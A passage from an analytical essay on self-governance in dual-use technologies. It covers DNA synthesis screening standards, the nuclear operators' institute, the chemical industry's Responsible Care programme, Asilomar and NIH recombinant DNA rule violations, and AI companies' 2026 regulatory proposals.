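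The same theory also explains the failures. Home Depot and other home improvement chains pushed large timber companies towards certified wood, but housebuilders, who compete in a more crowded market, kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price. Coffee growers adopted a common code, but Western companies wanted only about a fifth of the compliant coffee they produced.

Maurer thinks dual-use products differ from tuna in a way that helps self-governance. The risk of an ordinary accident grows with sales, but a terrorist needs to buy a dangerous piece of DNA only once, so every supplier takes on that risk as soon as it opens for business, however little it sells. The risk therefore acts like a fixed cost, and high fixed costs give anchor firms their leverage.

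Hardly anyone chooses a medicine based on who made the DNA used to develop it, so drug companies don't face the kind of consumer pressure that tuna companies face over dolphins. In the model presented in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012), drug companies care how safely their suppliers operate because they fear that a disaster would provoke regulation heavy enough to suppress the tool and the profits they expect from using it. The suppliers face lawsuits if their products lead to a disaster. When the buyers have strong market power, the rules they impose come close to the best rules a regulator could choose. But the fear of excessive regulation never replaces full legal liability in this model, and even makes matters worse. The private arrangement therefore depends partly on courts, which weakens any claim that companies can do without the state.

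### The gene synthesis standards

Several DNA companies were checking orders before there was a common standard. Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes how Blue Heron Biotechnology, near Seattle, at first checked only its customers' identities. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, it also began testing software that compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens. If the software found a close match, an employee with the right expertise looked into the sequence and the customer. By the mid-2000s many suppliers were screening orders, though their methods varied and a few refused to do it.

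Seven American, European and Asian companies formed a consortium in the summer of 2006 to make these practices more uniform. They set up a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Its founders wanted to prevent misuse and, according to Epstein and colleagues, to lobby for sensible regulation. A 2004 law had alarmed them by setting a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making smallpox virus without permission. Its definition of the virus was so loose that it might have included the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and manufacturers worried that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

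The German-led standard came from another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which five German companies, including Fischer's firm Entelechon, founded in April 2007. They agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct. Under the draft, software would compare each order with GenBank, the US government's public database of DNA sequences, and an expert would judge the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order. Maurer reports that a biologist with a doctorate might spend up to two hours on some orders, a significant burden when the average order cost about $10,000.

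In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed a cheaper method in which a computer would check orders against a preselected, frequently updated list of dangerous sequences, with no expert involved. Other companies objected that this was weaker than the checks many of them already ran. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". DNA2.0 and GeneArt had withdrawn the proposal by September.

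IASB met to finish its code in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009. US officials attended as observers, as did AstraZeneca, a drug company and one of the industry's biggest customers. AstraZeneca wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Maurer explains this as rational delegation. AstraZeneca let suppliers decide what to do, except perhaps to do nothing, because they knew much better than it did which checks would work and what they would cost.

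The journalist Corie Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that most companies outside IASB would not say at the meeting whether they would sign. John Mulligan of Blue Heron said it was hard to get competitors to agree on anything. He said they might not all sign the same document, but "it's going to come to the ...".

He was right. On 19 November five companies, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the American-led rival. By their own account in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their protocol required each member to:

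- compare the whole of every order with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database;
- establish who the customer was;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

The two companies that had wanted to do without experts in the summer had now accepted that a human expert would review any dangerous match. Tucker found only minor differences between the two standards. They differed more in how they were written. IASB had drafted its code openly with any company that wanted to take part, whereas the largest suppliers wrote theirs in secret and kept control of future changes. Smaller companies worried that nobody would consider their interests. They had some reason to worry, because in Engelhardt and Maurer's model established suppliers may be able to keep newcomers out by proposing a high standard.

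Maurer gives AstraZeneca much of the credit for the spread of private standards. He writes that companies that had bitterly opposed them quickly reversed themselves once AstraZeneca began to praise self-regulation, and that the standards had spread across the globe three months later. The rest of the record supports a more modest account of AstraZeneca's influence and of how far the standards spread. The cheaper proposal had collapsed by September, before the Cambridge meeting, although AstraZeneca may have made its views known earlier. GeneArt and Blue Heron told Lok that they already did much of what the IASB code required. Progress Educational Trust's *First synthetic biology code of conduct launched* lists seven companies that signed the code, five of which were IASB members. Tucker wrote in 2010 that most of the leading Chinese suppliers had endorsed neither standard. But he confirmed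 that AstraZeneca required its suppliers to follow the screening guidelines, so at least one anchor firm acted as the theory predicts.

The government was also working on screening. A federal advisory board had recommended mandatory screening in 2006, and officials had been working on guidelines since 2007. At the Cambridge meeting, a State Department official said that draft voluntary guidelines would appear by the end of the year. The companies therefore agreed on their standards under pressure from both a large customer and the government, and nobody can separate the two influences.

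The draft guidelines published on 27 November were less demanding than what the companies had just promised. Maurer blames heavy lobbying by the American firms. He says that many executives then argued that they were already exceeding the government's wishes, and that internal discussions about further private standards practically stopped. The discussions eventually resumed, and IGSC issued a second version of its protocol in 2017, which Epstein and colleagues describe as going beyond the official guidance in several respects. This history does not establish whether companies have followed the protocols.

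### When it pays to keep a promise

An agreement between companies is worth little if they can profit by pretending to follow it. In Shapiro's model, a firm stays honest if its reputation is worth more than the profit from cheating. That profit depends on how long the firm can cheat before someone catches it.

Suppose that a firm earns a premium *p* each year for its high standards, and that meeting them costs *c* a year. An honest firm keeps *p* − *c* a year for ever. A cheat saves the cost and keeps the whole of *p*, but only for *T* years, after which customers find out and it earns nothing. If the firm discounts future income at a rate *r*, honesty pays when

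(*p* − *c*) / *r* > *p*(1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*T*</sup>) / *r*.

The left side is the present value of the honest firm's income and the right side is the present value of the cheat's. The condition simplifies to (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> < *p* / *c*.

Suppose the premium is $3 million, the cost is $1 million and the discount rate is 10 percent. Honesty is worth $20 million. Cheating is worth about $19.5 million if customers take 11 years to discover it and about $20.4 million if they take 12, so it pays only if detection takes at least 12 years. Now suppose the firm is in a race and believes a company that falls behind this year may not exist in five. It cares much less about distant income, which we can represent by raising the discount rate to 50 percent. Honesty is now worth only $4 million, while a firm that cheats undetected for three years makes about $4.2 million, even though the safeguard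 costs the same and customers are just as vigilant.

Higher costs have a similar effect. At the original discount rate, if compliance costs $2 million instead of $1 million, cheating becomes profitable from the fifth year. In gene synthesis, Tucker argued that screening was so cheap, and the black market for dangerous DNA so small, that no supplier could gain by defecting. But Epstein and colleagues report that expert review proved expensive, particularly as the price of DNA fell and left less revenue to pay for it. Even if Tucker was right about 2010, falling prices could make defection profitable later.

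The calculation assumes that customers care about the standard enough to pay for it, and that the premium and costs stay the same each year. It also assumes that a firm that cheats knows roughly how long it can escape detection, and loses the whole premium for good once customers find out. The model leaves out fines, lawsuits and conscience, all of which would favour honesty. It also leaves out harm to anyone who is not a customer. Maurer found that companies rarely get a higher price for following a private standard and more often use it to keep their market share. In that case *p* is best understood as the profit on sales that the firm would otherwise lose.

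Detection is especially hard when disasters are rare. Tucker noted that Blue Heron's reviewers had found many orders containing pathogen sequences but no customer with malicious intent. A company that had never screened its orders might have had an equally clean record. Customers who wait for a disaster could therefore wait much longer than 12 years, so somebody has to test the supplier deliberately. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter did so by ordering a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and having it sent to a house in London. IASB later considered sending its members fake orders for dangerous sequences. Such tests are cheap, so a DNA company's *T* could be short if customers insisted on them.

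Honest firms also have a reason to report competitors that undercut them by cheating, although Maurer warns that companies may do even better by agreeing to overlook one another's lapses. He therefore cites the rule of thumb that the firms closest to consumers should pay for audits, since a scandal would hurt them most.

Punishing a company that cheats carries legal risks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, identifies direct sanctions as the most important requirement of an effective industry scheme, but warns that an association that imposes them may break antitrust law. A customer that drops a supplier on its own runs less legal risk, which is another advantage of relying on anchor firms.

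### The nuclear operators

The strongest industrial precedent is nuclear power, where companies policed one another without an anchor firm. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees summed up their motive in the title of his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The utilities believed that a second serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry, so each had good reason to care how safely the others operated.

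INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and grade its performance. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. Chief executives learn at a yearly gathering how their plants compare with their peers', so a poor grade is embarrassing. It also costs the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account in setting premiums. The chemical industry's programme, by contrast, began without sanctions.

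Rees also showed how far INPO depended on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For several years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the company that ran it did little in response. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company's board a severe assessment of its management, and this pressure soon led its two top executives to leave.

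The utilities were unusually well placed to cooperate. Most were monopolies in their own regions, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a reactor safely, and a nuclear plant is too large to hide. DNA manufacturers, by contrast, compete on price for the same customers, so a supplier that shares a cheaper way to screen gives up an advantage. They do resemble the utilities in one respect, since a single attack with synthetic DNA would probably lead to regulation of them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare, mainly because powerful dual-use technologies are rare, so there are few precedents to compare with INPO.

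### Where companies should keep to a norm

If this view is right, companies will follow a safety norm when buyers, insurers or rivals would lose from a breach and can find out about it. DNA suppliers that depend on large drug companies should screen orders more carefully than those that sell to many small customers who care only about price. Compliance should weaken as expert review makes up more of an order's price, or as cheaper machines let a supplier survive on a few undemanding customers. It should improve when someone starts testing suppliers with fake orders.

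The view also predicts that companies will break their promises when the harm would fall on strangers, when outsiders cannot check a safeguard, or when a race makes next year's sales matter more than a reputation ten years from now. AI companies' safety pledges are a hard test because all three conditions can hold at once. A company that kept an expensive pledge under those conditions, with no regulator threatening it, would be doing better than the view predicts.

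## The case that neither governs itself without the state

Government officials had a part in most of the successes described so far. NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions of funding, US officials sat in on the DNA manufacturers' meeting in 2009, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut Peach Bottom after INPO's criticism had failed. Some scholars conclude that the officials mattered more than scientists' norms or companies' customers. Historians of recombinant DNA, who mostly ask who had the right to decide, argue that biologists and industry kept legislators from controlling policy. Economists who study industry codes are mostly interested in whether the rules changed anyone's behaviour, and they argue that companies seldom keep to a code unless someone can punish a breach.

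### How biologists kept Congress out

On the day in June 1976 when NIH issued its Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning recombinant DNA research. The ban would have applied to Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The dispute soon reached Washington, where a government task force recommended comprehensive legislation. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an article by critics of the research, observed that scientists regulating themselves through NIH no longer controlled the matter. Members of Congress had introduced two bills by March 1977 and introduced fourteen more over the next few years.

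Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored one of the toughest bills. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. In a 1977 letter quoted in Distillations, Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

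Universities lobbied hard over federal legislation. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard administrators wanted a clause letting federal rules override local ones, and withdrew their support from a House bill when an amendment weakened its language on federal standards. Committee chairman Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Some professors thought the public had a right to check the research but kept quiet while the university lobbied. But not all researchers rejected binding rules. One draft statement from the period proposed using the health department's existing powers over dangerous microorganisms to enforce the NIH Guidelines, instead of passing a new law.

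Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argues that scientists resisted government regulation because of how Washington had funded research since the Second World War. Federal money reached them mainly through peer review, so they had learned to take it without feeling that the state controlled them. He calls their belief in a right to regulate themselves the central theme of the controversy.

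None of the bills became law, and by the early 1980s nearly all the controls on the research had gone. The historian Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) has a chapter titled "Derailing Legislation, 1977-1978", with a section that treats biomedical research as an "affected industry", a term more often used for companies facing regulation. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), Wright argues that governments, corporations, scientists and parts of the public settled the issue by pressing their interests, while the technical problems remained unresolved.

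Xconomy gives the scientists' explanation that NIH relaxed its rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear. A comparison with Britain partly tests this. From 1976 to 1978 the two countries had different policies, although their scientists had much the same evidence. Trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the British advisory group but not on the American committees, which supports Wright's explanation. After 1978, worries about international competition overcame the unionists' reservations, and British policy moved back towards American policy. But accumulating evidence of safety could also have caused this convergence, so it doesn't settle the argument.

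### Asilomar and the narrow question

Other critics fault the 1975 conference itself, which set aside questions such as the genetic alteration of humans. They object that only technical experts had a say, and that these experts considered only technical matters. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) lists many scholars who have raised this objection since the 1970s, including Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote the history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Ben Hurlbut argues that in a democracy people should shape a technology through a shared idea of the public good, and that its developers, who stand to profit, should not decide alone. He and Sheila Jasanoff have called for new global institutions that would bring more points of view to the governance of gene editing.

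Berg agreed with much of this description but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Asilomar succeeded because the participants stuck to plausible risks that experts could do something about. This narrow debate produced federal safety rules in sixteen months, and a wider one might well have taken years. Hurlbut would reply that someone still had to decide whether to alter human genes, and that Asilomar gave the public no say in which questions came first.

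In 2000, many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that the 1975 approach no longer suited new technologies, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting on AI at the same conference centre in January 2017. The participants produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements on research, ethics and long-term issues. Blue and Hogan argue that this repeated the old pattern with worse conflicts of interest. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, whereas wealthy people and technology institutions with money in AI organised the 2017 one, without leading critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru. They quote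 Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for his approach.

The comparison works for who attended. It works less well for what they discussed, since the 2017 principles cover the whole future of humanity, and Blue and Hogan themselves complain that this distracted attention from harms AI was already causing. They put less emphasis on another difference, that the AI principles were only a voluntary commitment by those who signed, with no equivalent of NIH to enforce them.

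### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programmes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

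Responsible Care listed more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", which it could in principle do by using less office paper. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year. One board member described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

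King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the glove was enough. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size had reported their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. The two economists used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated

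*RE* = *E* − *E*\*,

where *E* is a plant's weighted emissions and *E*\* is the amount they predicted for a plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry, that year. A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers. For each firm they averaged the scores of its plants, giving bigger plants more weight.

Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and sector. Between 1990 and 1996 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the study period, but the faster decline after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than before.

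The authors explain the poor performers by adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people it is least meant for. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a badge that makes it look like everyone else, and the badge may also help in court after an accident. If outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, a bad company can join and change nothing, while a good one gets little credit. A company that expects explicit sanctions, such as expulsion or exposure, has less reason to join to hide its record.

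The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox controlled for unmeasured differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

Later work makes the programme look worse on pollution and better on safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, adjusted for the kind of firm that chooses to join and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its own by 4 percent a year. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for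 every hundred plants, though a second statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The commercial view would predict this contrast, because an explosion damages the company's own plant while its pollution harms the neighbours.

King reports in his article for the Tuck School of Business that the industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership and adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He says his more recent research suggests these changes helped. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, found that the outside certification that became compulsory in 2005 had no significant effect on accidents. The study did not measure pollution, where the programme had done worst, but it gives some reason to doubt that outside certification is enough.

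### Six attempts compared

The economists' evidence comes from one industry. Loke, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's case studies during a summer fellowship, looked for patterns across several technologies. He collected twenty possible cases from internet searches, the literature and colleagues, and spent an hour or two on each. He gave every case 5, 3 or 1 for how far private actors led it (*P*), how far it dealt with harm to outsiders (*H*) and how far it involved technology (*T*), and combined the scores as

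(2*P* + *H* + 2*T*) / 5.

A case that rated high on private leadership and technology but moderate on harm would therefore score 4.6. Seven cases seemed similar enough to AI, and he dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six were the secrecy about fission, Asilomar, biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous papers, the synthetic biologists' failed standard, the DNA manufacturers' standards and an unsuccessful effort in nanotechnology.

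Loke found five factors that seemed to make self-governance more likely: a vivid risk, the prospect that government would otherwise step in, a small field, support from gatekeepers, and support from well-known scientists. The two most successful cases were the secrecy around fission research and Asilomar. He also noticed that governments usually took over afterwards. In 1946, for instance, Congress put secrecy about nuclear research into law.

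He acknowledges that his ratings are subjective, that half or more of the cases come from biology, and that he is not a historian. He may have missed industries where self-governance developed slowly, because he searched for distinct episodes. His comparison also isn't independent support for Maurer's emphasis on gatekeepers, since he relied most heavily on Maurer's book. Finally, somebody attempted self-governance in all six cases. To learn what makes an attempt more likely, he would also need to study technologies that nobody tried to restrain, including some where the government was threatening to act.

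### Why a threat produces promises

The threat of regulation can be written as a simple bargain. Suppose a law would cost each company *R*, and a voluntary code costing *c* would reduce the chance of a law from *q*<sub>0</sub> to *q*<sub>1</sub>. Companies gain from adopting the code together if

*c* < (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*R*.

In experiments, Malhotra, a Stanford political economist, and two colleagues asked environmental activists, officials and ordinary citizens how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging (Malhotra 2019). The researchers then described voluntary alternatives that either half or all of the companies would adopt, with either a demanding standard (70 percent recycled plastic) or a weak one (30 percent). In their simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 percent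 when every company made a weak promise and 4 percent when every company made a demanding one.

If we treat those figures as the chance of a law that would cost each company $20 million, the weak promise is worth $10.4 million to each company and the demanding one $12.8 million, so no company should pay more than $2.4 million extra for the demanding one. The threat of a law therefore produces codes that many companies sign but that have modest terms, and Responsible Care fits this description fairly well.

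The companies must then keep the promise, but their interests diverge. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. If fifty companies contribute equally to the effect of the weak promise, each gains only about $208,000 from its own participation. If following the code costs each company more than that, every company is tempted to leave the work to the others. The threat of a law may also recede. Once the chance of a law falls to 10 percent, a code that removes it entirely is worth only $2 million.

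Regulators can change this calculation by watching individual companies. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But they were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, and those with bad records were less likely to follow through. Steady inspection seems to work better than using the threat of sanctions to get companies to make promises.

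### What AI companies ask for

Some AI companies have come to accept a version of this view. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) noted that they revised their voluntary commitments unilaterally and that no institution could compel them to delay or withdraw a model. By September, when they made their White House pledge, several were making their own proposals for outside bodies. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the five most vocal developers.

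| Company | Proposed body | Power over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent assessors, assigned at random |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new licensing body | Would license models for deployment | Testing as part of licensing |
| Google | The Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and government supervise | Developers would certify themselves before releasing a much more capable model | Annual audits by established firms |
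| OpenAI | A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal testing centre | Not addressed | Independent audits under state law |
| Meta | None | Rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

Meta offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training is under way, but argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Under Google's plan, auditors would begin by asking whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass. Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

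Of the 2026 proposals, only Anthropic's would clearly give an outside body the final decision on a release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also backed a House bill, the FRONTIER act, that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that such evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that rules must also oblige companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

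A company's request for regulation is weak evidence about its motives. It may want to be safe but fear losing to rivals who are not, and only a law can bind those rivals. It may want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford, or hope that a mild law will prevent a harsh one. A company also risks little by asking when the answer is likely to be no, and Rubio-Licht reports that the Trump administration did not accept the industry's account of the risks. The argument over state law resembles Harvard's lobbying in the 1970s. Anthropic opposes letting federal law override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, while OpenAI treats state laws as an interim step toward a national standard.

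### Restraint without a regulator

The secrecy over fission research is the best counterexample to the claim that self-governance always needs the state, because Loke found no threat of regulation behind it. The case is still consistent with a more modest claim, that self-governance needs either a threat of regulation or another strong motive, such as the fear of a German bomb in this case.

King and Lenox also allow for alternatives to the state, suggesting that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, campaigners or journalists. They note that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which Joseph Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that some ways of proving how an AI company runs its models require a trusted third party to verify them, so they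 cannot work if companies only regulate themselves. The paper allows that an industry consortium could provide that third party by setting up independent auditors.

A rule written to avoid a law can still be useful. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, grants that Responsible Care may have begun as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but finds its later audits and compulsory standards remarkable. Legislation can also be the worse option. If Kennedy's bill had passed, federal inspectors might have spent years guarding against hazards that biologists soon considered exaggerated. NIH could also loosen its Guidelines more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

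### Compliance that follows the threat

If this view is right, scientists and companies should behave alike when they face the same chance of punishment, and a laboratory's behavior should change when that chance does. Neither rival view predicts this. Professors who could lose a grant should follow a rule more closely than those who could not. Companies not bound by the rule should follow it while Congress is considering a bill, then lose interest if the bill fails.

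If this view is right, new codes should appear soon after a scandal, while legislators are paying attention, and should have easy terms and many signatories. Once the threat of legislation recedes, signatories should drop the most burdensome promises first. It would be strong evidence against the view if developers kept a burdensome rule for years after the threat had passed, with no customer or funder insisting on it.

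## Who followed the recombinant DNA rules, 1976 to 1987

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 allow the closest thing to a controlled comparison between scientists and companies. Both groups used the same techniques, but the rules were binding only on those who received federal money. Both known violations came from universities, though violations by companies were harder to detect.

### What the Guidelines required

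At first the Guidelines bound only researchers whom NIH supported (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In March 1977, NIH's director reported that other federal agencies had endorsed them for work they conducted or funded (Fredrickson, 1977, *An overview of the role of NIH and other Federal Agencies*). A scientist who broke the rules could lose their grant.

The Guidelines turned Asilomar's graded precautions into four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. The lowest level, P1, required ordinary good laboratory practice. At the highest, P4, researchers worked through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets and showered before they left. NIH limited cultures to ten litres, far too little for manufacturing.

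Each institution's biosafety committee certified to NIH every year that it had reviewed the laboratories' facilities, procedures and training. The scientist in charge of a project had to report safety problems in writing to the committee and to NIH. Before anyone could use a new plasmid to carry genes, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had to approve it, and then the NIH director had to certify it. The RAC met only quarterly, and the NIH office that ran the system described itself as "desperately understaffed", according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission. NIH therefore depended heavily on scientists to report themselves.

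Companies could set up similar committees and send their proposals to the RAC. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on it, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly did so around 1980, when the RAC was writing safety standards for large-scale production. The RAC's members then had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets.

### The insulin gene at UCSF

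In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, including groups led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and by Walter Gilbert at Harvard. The UCSF group wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322. Two postdoctoral researchers in Herbert Boyer's UCSF laboratory had designed it to be easier to work with than existing plasmids and less likely to spread between bacteria.

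The RAC provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322 in mid-January but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer called his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there called Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not know that approval and certification were different. He told Rutter he was going ahead with the plasmid, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

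At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones with it but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The university's biosafety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March an NIH official told a conference in Utah, with Goodman present, that nobody could use the plasmid yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene.

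Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. He later testified that he had worded the call to tell Stetten what had happened without making formal disclosure necessary, and that they had agreed to destroy the clones. By the university's account, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, he used it to clone the gene again. Rutter and Goodman announced the success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, after tests showed it was among the safest plasmids available.

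The chairman of the biosafety committee heard rumours from a technician in May, but in June his committee still did not know enough to recognise a violation. NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of the violation on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned with questions. His article appeared three weeks later and led to Senate hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported that other scientists were now asking how UCSF had worked so fast, since the Harvard group was taking considerably longer. UCSF and NIH both investigated, but neither punished anyone.

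The case counts against the view that scientists police one another effectively. Members of the laboratory had known of the breach since February and NIH's deputy director since March, yet none of them formally reported it. On 7 March, while the breach was still secret, Maxine Singer of NIH told a National Academy of Sciences forum that biosafety committees were showing "a diligent and serious commitment" to the Guidelines. Her talk is in the record of the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's hearings, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She had some evidence, since scientists had willingly destroyed materials that the Asilomar recommendations had allowed but the Guidelines prohibited. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach that spring might have helped the strict bills in Congress pass.

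More details emerged in a patent dispute between the University of California and Eli Lilly. In December 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had kept the DNA from the uncertified plasmid and had published data from it as if they had used pMB9. Gilbert, who testified as an expert, had compared the published DNA fragments with those in Ullrich's notebook. They began and ended at the same points, which was unlikely to happen twice. Gilbert had led the rival team and so was not a neutral witness, but Ullrich and one of the university's own experts agreed that chance was an unlikely explanation for one of the fragments. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed the DNA. The judge did not believe them, because in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters recording a decision to keep it. The judge held the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that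 holding in 1997, so the ruling is useful mainly as evidence of what happened in the laboratory.

### Charles Thomas and Martin Cline

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and he openly called the dangers imaginary. Late in 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, used the Freedom of Information Act to search NIH's files and found no formal agreement covering Thomas's experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated.

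The investigators cleared Thomas. He had filed many other documents, and he, Harvard and NIH shared the blame for the missing one. Everyone they interviewed in his laboratory said that he followed the rules, whatever he thought of them. He had misled Harvard's biosafety committee by claiming that NIH was withholding grants until the committee approved his laboratory, but this did not breach the Guidelines. Although he was cleared, Thomas lost five months of funding, while the UCSF researchers who had broken the rules lost none.

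Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked the university's human-subjects board to let him try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. The board consulted four outside experts, who all judged the experiment premature. Cline had meanwhile avoided biosafety committee review by promising to cut up the DNA before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan argues that cutting up the DNA would have made the treatment less likely to work and possibly more dangerous.

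In July 1980 Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy for thalassemia, a red blood cell disorder. He used recombinant DNA after telling the patients and his collaborators that he would not. The day after he finished in Naples, the UCLA board rejected his proposal. The Guidelines applied abroad because they covered any experiment with molecules made with federal money.

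Rumours spread among blood researchers and reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist interested in gene therapy. A colleague at NIH telephoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for further funding or for similar research.

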